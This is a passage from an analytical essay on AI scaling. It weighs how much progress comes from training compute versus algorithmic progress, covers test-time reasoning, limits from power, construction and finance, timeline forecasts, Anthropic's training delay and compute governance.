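In the same month, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that successful networks contain a lot of human design. Convolutional networks work well on images partly because their designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. The history supports Brooks, since Google's 16,000 processor cores had no obvious advantage over AlexNet's two graphics cards. Sutton could reply that convolution is a much more general assumption than hand-written rules about cats or faces. That is a fair defence, but researchers still have to work out which assumptions are general enough, and they cannot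 do that just by adding compute.

Data is another limit. According to the corrected formula, an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.95. A model that balances size and data well could reach the same loss with only about 2.7 times Gopher's compute. Language models also depend on human knowledge, because they get most of what they know from text that people wrote, although nobody has to turn it into rules.

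Sutton's explanation also relies on the falling price of computation. Prices did fall, but since 2020 the rise in spending has contributed far more to the growth of training compute, and companies could choose to stop spending that money. The methods in Sutton's examples suited the available hardware, so Hooker's hardware lottery argument applies to them too.

The lesson is most convincing as advice about choosing between methods. A method that keeps improving as compute grows is usually a better long-term choice than one that does well now but has stopped improving. How much of the progress came from compute rather than better methods is a separate question that requires measurement.

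### Practice and longer reasoning

Until about 2024, developers spent most of their training compute on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. They have since found two other uses for compute that improve results. One is reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics questions or code with tests. This training makes the model more likely to repeat the steps in its successful attempts. The other is to let the finished model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Reinforcement learning makes this more useful because it rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers.

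Longer reasoning takes more compute because a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP for every token it generates, not counting attention. For a model of Chinchilla's size, a direct answer of 100 tokens takes 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as much. Generating about 420 million of the longer answers would use as much compute as training the model did.

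The Chinese company DeepSeek measured both effects in its January 2025 report on the model R1. Reinforcement learning raised the score of an experimental version, R1-Zero, on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics exam, from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%. This used 64 times as much compute per question and removed more than half of the remaining errors without changing the model's weights. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, compared with 3.4 × 10²⁴ for V3, the model it started from, so the additional training used less than a fifth as much compute as the original training. Mathematics is a favourable case because a program can check the answers, and gains on one exam do not show how much other work would improve.

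Broader measurements show a similar pattern. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. The 8-point difference probably overstates the effect of reasoning itself, because developers have also put their newest methods and most of their effort into reasoning models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a growing share of improvement comes from techniques applied after pre-training, with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. It also finds that more compute for pre-training continued to help.

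These techniques have added to the demand for chips, because developers now need compute for each difficult question as well as for each new model. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Those totals cover everything from pre-training to answering customers' questions.

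## How much of AI progress comes from compute and how much from better algorithms?

Training a language model to predict text as well as GPT-2 took about 1/700 as much compute in 2026 as in 2019, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The compute needed fell 2.5-fold every year. Researchers call the cause algorithmic progress, which covers better network designs, better training methods and, in most accounts, better data. Developers were also increasing their training compute about fivefold a year, so each new generation of models benefited from both more compute and better algorithms.

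### Holding performance fixed

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach a fixed level of performance. If a certain test score takes 8 × 10²² FLOP one year and 2 × 10²² the next, algorithms have become four times as efficient. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this as a shift of the whole curve to the left on a graph of capability against training compute. A developer can then train an equally good model with less compute, or a better one with the same amount.

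Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, review the main earlier estimates. For image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute required to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. For language models, the standard figure came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared hundreds of published models. It found that the compute required for a given performance halved every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year, and put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. (Spread evenly over those eleven years, 22,000-fold is 2.5-fold a year.)

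This method has trouble separating the effects of compute and algorithms because the two improved together. If every newer model has both more compute and better algorithms, a strong effect of compute and a weak effect of algorithms would explain the data about as well as the reverse. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could cut the estimated total by a factor of about ten. The remaining gain, about 2,200-fold over eleven years, would still mean doubling every year.

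### Estimates from benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two effects with models that differ only in compute. They first combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, on which GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then assumed that a model's score follows

score = k × ln(training compute) + b

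Here k is the benefit from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The team estimated k from Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation share the same methods and data but differ in size. Using the average k of 0.168, the team found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. To get a year's worth of that improvement from compute alone, a developer would have had to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

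The result depends heavily on k, because k is in the denominator of an exponent:

| Models used to find k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute required | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

The team was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it, so the team's overall range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. Each family contains only four models, so the estimate of k is based on twelve models.

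Estimates based on benchmarks are also broader than those based on text prediction, because they include the effects of everything developers do to a model after pre-training, such as reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates for the whole process, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. Estimates also depend on which models are compared. A comment on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* attributes that post's very high figure mainly to Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which are widely thought to have made up for inefficient algorithms with a lot of compute. Almost any later model that matches one of them will therefore look like a great advance.

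### Taking the improvements out again

In experiments, Gundlach and colleagues replaced one component at a time in a small modern transformer with an older version and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings would give a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, the standard recurrent network before transformers, but the improvements overlapped, and all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

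The team did not test three other kinds of improvement, but took rough figures for them from earlier research: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. With these included, the total improvement is 76-fold. The 2024 estimate of 22,000-fold is about 290 times as large.

To look for the missing factor, the team trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to 20 or 30 million. Ten times as much compute cut the transformers' avoidable loss by 19% and the LSTMs' by 14%, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. An early transformer, without the improvements made since 2017, gained almost as much from extra compute as a modern one.

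Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. They separately calculated the benefit of switching from Kaplan's balance of parameters and data to Chinchilla's, and found that this benefit also grows with scale.

| Change | Reduction in compute | Share of the gain, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers with Kaplan's balance | 352-fold | 72% |
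| From Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. By this account, algorithms became 2.1 times as efficient each year, and 88% of the gain came from two changes that help mainly at large scale. For a developer limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might have been only 20-fold. The team notes that this is less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give in ten years.

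The evidence is much stronger for the small networks than for the extrapolation. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, or about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule, so the trend has to hold while compute grows by a further factor of more than 60,000. When the team changed the gap between the two slopes by 25% either way and kept the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold (1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year), which includes the 2024 study's total. Few researchers have studied how LSTMs scale, and better settings might narrow the gap. But counting only FLOP leaves out one of the transformer's main advantages, that it uses parallel chips much more fully than a recurrent network does.

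Gundlach and colleagues calculated the figure of 3.7 for the Chinchilla balance with constants that Hoffmann's team originally published and Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. With the corrected constants, the figure is about 2.3. This would hardly affect the paper's main conclusion, because the 352-fold figure is what remained after Gundlach's team divided out the gain from rebalancing, and a smaller gain from rebalancing would mean a larger one from the transformer.

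### An improvement that grows with compute

A made-up example shows why such improvements make algorithmic progress hard to measure. Suppose an old design's avoidable loss halves with every 1,000-fold increase in compute, a new design's halves with every 100-fold increase, and the two perform equally well at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

| Avoidable loss | Compute with the old design | Compute with the new design | Saving |
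|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ | none |
| 1 | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁸ | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 10²² | 10²⁰ | 100-fold |
| 0.25 | 10²⁵ | 10²² | 1,000-fold |

A developer who adopts the new design at 10¹⁶ FLOP and then quadruples its compute every year will see the saving double every year. An analyst who compares the developer's models with the old design will report steady algorithmic progress, even though nobody has invented anything since the first year and a comparison with the first model of the new design would show no progress.

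Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with ever more compute. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little unless the analyst also states the baseline and the scale.

These results also suggest that developers with more compute can benefit more from a new algorithm. A university group that never trains a model with more than 10¹⁶ FLOP would gain nothing from the new design in the example, while a company training at 10²² FLOP would reduce the compute it needs by a factor of 1,000.

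### Did developers look for what suited them?

Algorithmic progress would not necessarily fade if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues accept that past improvements favoured large scale, but suggest this may be because developers were looking for algorithms that work well with a lot of compute. Companies that expected to have five times as much compute the next year had little reason to perfect methods for small training runs.

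To show what is at stake, they describe an extreme case in which

capability = the lesser of A and T, multiplied by T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because T is still the lesser of the two. If T then rises to 100, capability jumps to 10,000. In a world like this, even brilliant research would soon stop helping a developer with a fixed amount of compute. But if researchers can choose what kind of algorithm to look for, a developer in that position would start looking for ones that make better use of small runs, as some academic groups already do.

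This reply is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The best support may be the 700-fold fall in the compute required to match GPT-2, which Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote without breaking it down. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the move away from LSTMs cannot explain any of that fall, and the target was a fixed and fairly modest level of performance. The figure is hard to reconcile with the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, in which the improvements since 2017 gave small transformers less than a tenfold gain. Better data could explain part of the difference, since the experiments did not vary the data.

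### Compute for experiments

Developing better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of its models (cited in Cunningham et al.). The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Studies of Chinese companies and of the open OLMo 3 models found similar proportions.

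Improvements whose benefits grow with scale make this problem worse. In the example above, a researcher who compared the two designs at 10¹⁶ FLOP would see no difference and might drop the better one. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some good algorithms may do worse than existing ones at small scale, so only researchers who can run large experiments would discover them.

How much a shortage of compute limits research depends on whether researchers can replace compute with more thought. Suppose a laboratory's researchers become ten times as productive, perhaps because AI helps them, while its compute for experiments stays the same. If thought and compute are interchangeable and initially contribute equally, research speeds up by (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 times. If every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, research doesn't speed up at all. A common compromise in economics is to multiply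 the square roots of the two inputs, which gives a speedup of √10, or about 3.2 times.

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out whether labour can replace compute in AI research. They looked at how the leading AI companies had changed their mix of staff and compute as relative prices changed. The data suggest that labour can largely replace compute if small experiments remain informative as the leading models grow, but not if experiments have to grow along with the models. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and say it is still unclear which assumption is right.

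Researchers can also get by with less compute if they choose their experiments better. Learning twice as much from the same compute would help a laboratory as much as doubling its compute for experiments. That doubling would take about seven months if the laboratory's compute grew as fast as the world's stock of AI chips.

In July 2026 METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, published a test of whether AI agents keep finding improvements when they have more to spend. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found their first improvements cheaply, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People working on the same problem need roughly $2,500 for each further 1% improvement. Cunningham and colleagues interpret this as a sign that agents soon use up the easy ideas. However, the curve showing the agents' progress comes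 from a single run.

### Anthropic's speed-up in 2026

In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff had spent 11 weeks working with Anthropic's internal data, including its training compute, algorithmic efficiency and unreleased models' scores. They also held about 15 interviews.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess was that the use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR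 considered this number very uncertain.

Anthropic's training compute kept growing and kept improving its models, but it grew no faster than before the speed-up. The central estimates of Ho and colleagues can illustrate what this implies, though only roughly, because Anthropic's index and history differ from theirs. Before the speed-up, the leading models gained 0.55 points a year on their scale, about 0.30 from algorithms and 0.25 from compute. If compute kept adding 0.25 a year while the total rose 1.9-fold to 1.05, the contribution of everything else must have risen 2.7-fold, from 0.30 to 0.80.

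Outsiders cannot check most of METR's case. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the lead author of the 2018 study of critical batch sizes, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he says that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster, and that it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is helping.

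METR urged caution because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI is improving fastest, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that engineering had become 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the work and better algorithms also depend on compute for experiments.

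The earlier speed-up that came with reasoning models was just as hard to explain. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more inference compute within the same few months, so the data cannot show how much each contributed.

It is also unclear whether help from AI can keep speeding up progress if compute stops growing. One more point on Epoch AI's index is worth roughly 15% more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that progress would sustain itself only if one more point also made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated the increase at about 9% per point, even taking at face value a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. They thought the figure was rising, and they wrote two months before METR published its findings.

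### How far can the two be separated?

Studies that cover the whole process suggest that compute and algorithms have contributed similar amounts, though the estimates vary widely. In the 2024 study's figures, efficiency rose by more than four orders of magnitude and training compute by seven, so algorithms account for nearly 40% of the combined gain in orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues' central estimates put the algorithmic share at a little over half, with a range from about 20% to 90%. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60% to 80%.

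None of these shares accounts for the compute used to find the algorithms. If most research compute goes into experiments, some of the progress attributed to better algorithms is also due to compute. The help that METR observed at Anthropic also uses compute, because AI assistants run on the same kinds of chip. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for its own programmers had grown 100-fold in six months.

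A more basic difficulty is that, even with perfect data, the split between compute and algorithms can depend on which is changed first. In the made-up example, a developer that moves from the old design at 10¹⁶ FLOP to the new one at 10²² cuts its avoidable loss from 2 to 0.25, which is three halvings. If it adds the compute first, compute accounts for two halvings and the new design for one, so algorithms get a third of the credit. If it changes the design first, the loss stays the same until it adds the compute, so algorithms get no credit. The transformer is a less extreme case because it was already several times as efficient as an LSTM in the smallest experiments, but most of its estimated advantage in 2023 existed only because developers had the compute to use it.

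## Can compute keep growing, and what would a slowdown do?

According to Epoch AI, the compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. Both trends can continue only as long as the largest runs use a growing share of the world's chips.

### How long the gap can last

Suppose the largest run uses 5% of the world's available capacity, and capacity grows as fast as chip sales. The run's share then doubles every year:

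| Years from now | Share of capacity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 4 | 80% |

The largest run's share of capacity reaches 100% after 4.3 years, and from then on the run can grow only as fast as capacity. The slowdown would come earlier in practice, because no developer can get every chip. If one company could use at most 20% of capacity, its largest run would reach that limit in two years.

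This example assumes every run lasts equally long, but runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, which lets developers do more training on the same chips. If this trend continues, the capacity a run occupies has to grow only 5 / 1.4 = 3.6-fold a year, and runs that start at 5% of the world's capacity would take more than eight years to fill it.

But there is a limit to how long a training run should last. A developer that wants the best model by a certain date can start early, or wait and train with better algorithms and chips. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and chips deliver 1.35 times as much compute per dollar, together they improve at a continuous rate of g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.4 a year. The effective compute of a run of L years ending on that date is then proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g, or 8.6 months.

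| Length of run | Result, relative to the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

Epoch AI also estimated a limit of 8.6 months, with a range of 6 to 14, and expects the longest training runs to reach it around May 2027 (90% range August 2025 to September 2029). Faster algorithmic progress would lower the limit, to under six months at the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. Once runs stop getting longer, fivefold yearly growth in compute requires five times as much capacity each year, as in the first example.

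Leading AI developers still have some room to increase their share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025, for everything from experiments to answering users, and that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half. Much of the rest was used for other purposes, such as choosing posts and advertisements for social media feeds. OpenAI had been quadrupling its computing power each year while the world's stock roughly tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% and kept outgrowing the world's stock at that rate, they would use about 80% within five years.

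After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry did. Spending on AI chips and data centres would then have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

### Electricity, packaging and memory

The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November 2026 that data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the projection already allows for shortages of memory chips, power equipment and advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. The IEA expects these shortages to last for years. Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can supply,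 and the agency says some will never be built.

Renewable projects take one to five years to build, and power lines can take three to five times as long, according to TechRadar's *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids*. Some companies plan to generate their own electricity instead of relying on the grid, but gas turbines are also scarce. Projects totalling over 2,500 gigawatts (GW) are stuck in connection queues worldwide, according to *IEA* (2026), a report by the Emirati news agency WAM, though these include wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres.

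A rough estimate from IEA and OpenAI figures suggests that electricity would slow the growth of computing power somewhat from its current 2.5-fold a year, but would not stop it. The IEA expects another 120 GW of data centres before 2030, about 90 GW of it for AI. The 93 large AI sites it tracks had 17 GW in September 2026, and growth from there to 107 GW by the end of 2029 would be about 1.8-fold a year. OpenAI's recent figures suggest that computing per watt also rises by about a third every year, so computing power would grow 2.3-fold a year. The 93 sites leave out some existing AI capacity, however, and if the starting point were 30 GW, computing power would grow only 2-fold a year.

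### Build times

A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so the largest sites of 2028 are already under construction or in planning. If the record for compute at a single site keeps growing at its recent pace, it will reach about 4.5 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, somewhat more than the 3.7 million expected at Meta's Hyperion. But such schedules change quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*, from June 2026, listed no site above 1.1 million before October 2027, yet Colossus 2 had reached 1.5 million by November 2026.

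Larger expansions need more preparation. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) gives these estimates:

| What a developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
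| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase adds roughly a year. Investors are also likely to wait for returns from each stage of expansion before paying for the next, so the delays accumulate. On this reasoning, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2035 instead of 2030.

OpenAI's compute spending had not shown the expected slowdown by 2026. It was growing 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI forecast the slowdown, and the company planned to triple it in 2026, to $50 billion. Lead times can also be much shorter than usual, as when xAI built the first Colossus site in 122 days.

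### Money

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, the five companies as a group would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding, which would make investor sentiment more important.

That mood worsened in autumn 2026, when a sell-off in AI shares pushed the S&P 500 into a correction and wiped out the Nasdaq's gains for the year, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The Roundhill Neocloud ETF, which invests in AI infrastructure companies, had lost over 43% in 2026 by the time of the IEA's report.

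The leading developers could still raise money. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19 and raised $81 billion, the most of any company on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Its market value has since fallen from $2 trillion to about $1.3 trillion. The $81 billion would pay for two years of compute at Anthropic's third-quarter rate of nearly $40 billion a year, or about one year if that spending kept growing fourfold a year, not counting revenue.

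### The 2024 forecast, two years on

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined how large a training run would be technically possible by the end of the decade.

| Limit | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
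| Delays within each training step | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 used, was likely to be feasible, and that power would probably be the first limit. Such a run would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1-405B, which needed 27 MW. Epoch AI assumed that by 2030 chips would be four times as energy-efficient, that shorter number formats would double that gain, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these reduce the power required by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 GW. A later study with the electricity industry's research institute gave a range of 4 to 16 GW.

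Construction has kept up with the forecast so far. The study projected single sites of 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle had already reached about 1.1 GW by mid-2026, at a cost of some $35 billion. The study also projected that AI data centres in the United States would grow to about 30 GW by 2030. The 93 sites the IEA tracks will have about 50 GW when complete, though they are spread around the world.

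It is harder to tell whether training runs have kept up, because developers have published little about their newest models. In mid-2026, the largest known run was still the one for Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the record had grown fivefold a year from there, it would have passed 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. The hardware for such a run exists, since Colossus 2 could perform nearly twice that many operations in 100 days at 30% of its peak speed. From Grok 4's level, fivefold annual growth would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in spring 2029, and 2.5-fold annual growth would reach it in early 2032.

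The study did not analyse whether anyone would pay for such a run, which now looks like the greater uncertainty. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding cannot sustain the pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, repeating this decade's growth in pre-training compute would take until about 2050.

### Compute as an input to forecasts

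Because compute grows more steadily than most other things in AI, forecasters have used it to estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report started from the human brain. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a billion seconds of growing up (about 32 years) takes 10²⁴ FLOP. Other comparisons gave much higher figures, up to 10⁴¹ FLOP for the whole of evolution. Cotra combined these figures into a range for the compute needed to train AI that would transform the economy, lowered that range each year to allow for better algorithms, and estimated when a developer could afford that much compute. Her median estimate was around 2050.

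Such a forecast depends on growth rates. For example, suppose an ability needs 20,000 times as much compute as the largest training run so far, using today's algorithms.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Years to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 3.7 |
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 4.9 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.9-fold | 6.4 |

In the last row, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute. This might happen because researchers need compute to test their ideas, an effect that newer models are designed to capture. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and later surpass the best people at nearly all mental work. It assumes that compute is used to train AI systems, run experiments and run the AI researchers that do a growing share of the research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation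 in ~2032* (2026) is based on that model but makes deliberately conservative assumptions. At current growth rates, its median date for AI to automate more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032.

### What slower growth would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI agents complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. It had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The model assumes that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that efficiency improves only through experiments that use compute. Since the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, it follows that

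growth rate of time horizon = k × growth rate of compute

where k is a constant. These are exponential rates, so halving the rate means going from 5-fold to 2.2-fold a year. If compute for research and training slowed from 5-fold to 2.5-fold growth, the time horizon would double every 12 months instead of every seven.

OpenAI's spending plans, as the press reported them in 2025, implied slower growth in compute from about 2028. Under those plans, the model predicts that agents will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. An 80% success rate on these tasks would come seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

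As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as the theory requires, but it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. If that flattening is real, the delays are longer, growing from two years to seven for week-long tasks, for example.

The model's weak point is its assumption that only compute limits research. Allowing for human researchers makes little difference, since halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers could matter much more, but the model assumes they can't drive progress without more compute. METR later found that Anthropic's models began to improve almost twice as fast without faster growth in training compute. This is hard to reconcile with time-horizon growth being strictly proportional to compute growth, unless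 compute for experiments began to grow faster.

*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* considers an abrupt cut in compute instead of slower growth. It uses a modified AI Futures Model to compare two equally capable companies, one whose compute stays frozen and one that loses 90% of it. The second company progresses about six times more slowly (80% range 3.5 to 8). At first it progresses ten times more slowly because it trains with a tenth of the compute, but it keeps its existing models and continues to find better algorithms, which make each remaining FLOP more useful. One of the two most important inputs, how much research depends on compute for experiments, came from a poll of AI researchers, so the sixfold figure partly reflects expert opinion.

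### Six weeks at one company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company was slowing down to improve safety. It had moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Modelling by the AI Futures Project suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that this estimate is probably slightly too low.

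Research continues during the delay, which helps explain why the effect is so small. The company can still use its chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and inference, and the postponed run can then start with better algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, six weeks of progress makes training about 13% more efficient. This shortens a 120-day run to 106 days, which by itself recovers two of the six weeks.

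Competitors also carry on when one company delays a model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. Six weeks is substantial for Anthropic's position in the race, but if a rival is one month behind, a delay of any length at the leading company can postpone the first dangerous model by at most a month. A general slowdown in compute has no such limit because it holds back the rivals too, and its effect grows every year. After four years, fivefold growth a year multiplies compute by 625, while 2.5-fold growth multiplies it by about 39.

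The AI Futures Project favours a pause in AI research and an international agreement, so it has a reason to want more than voluntary delays. But it rates another of Anthropic's measures more highly, which is to wait 14 days before using a new model for research on future models. Lifland estimates that applying this wait to every improvement from now on would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposed for legislation, would delay them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively.

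For similar reasons, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a cap on a company's total compute for research and development, with a limit on individual training runs only as a backstop. How long a limit's effect lasts depends partly on how the limit ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that a restriction on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly and developers can largely catch up. A shortage of chips or electricity leaves developers little spare capacity for catching up, because suppliers still have to build it. But if a law limited training and not chip purchases, developers could keep buying chips and have them ready when the limit ended.

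## Why might hardware be a good point at which to govern AI?

A limit on compute only works if somebody can find the chips, count them and, if necessary, withhold them. Nobody can do this with an algorithm, which spreads once published, or with a finished model, which anyone with the file can copy. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, argued before most of the field did that hardware offered policymakers "one tangible point of control" because it was more centralised than software or data, easier to monitor and harder to hide.

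Hwang argued this because neural networks were moving from general-purpose processors to specialised ones, and governments already used trade policy and subsidies to intervene in the long international supply chain for those chips. Hwang also warned that the opportunity might not last. New methods of learning from a few examples could reduce the need for compute, and fear of losing access to chips would encourage people to work on those methods. Language models did learn to pick up a task from a few examples, but GPT-3 got this ability from a training run that used about 160 times the compute of GPT-2's, so in this respect hardware became more useful to regulators.

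### Four properties, tested against the history

The fullest case for compute governance, which means monitoring or steering AI development through access to chips and their use, comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They rate compute and the other ingredients of AI on four properties:

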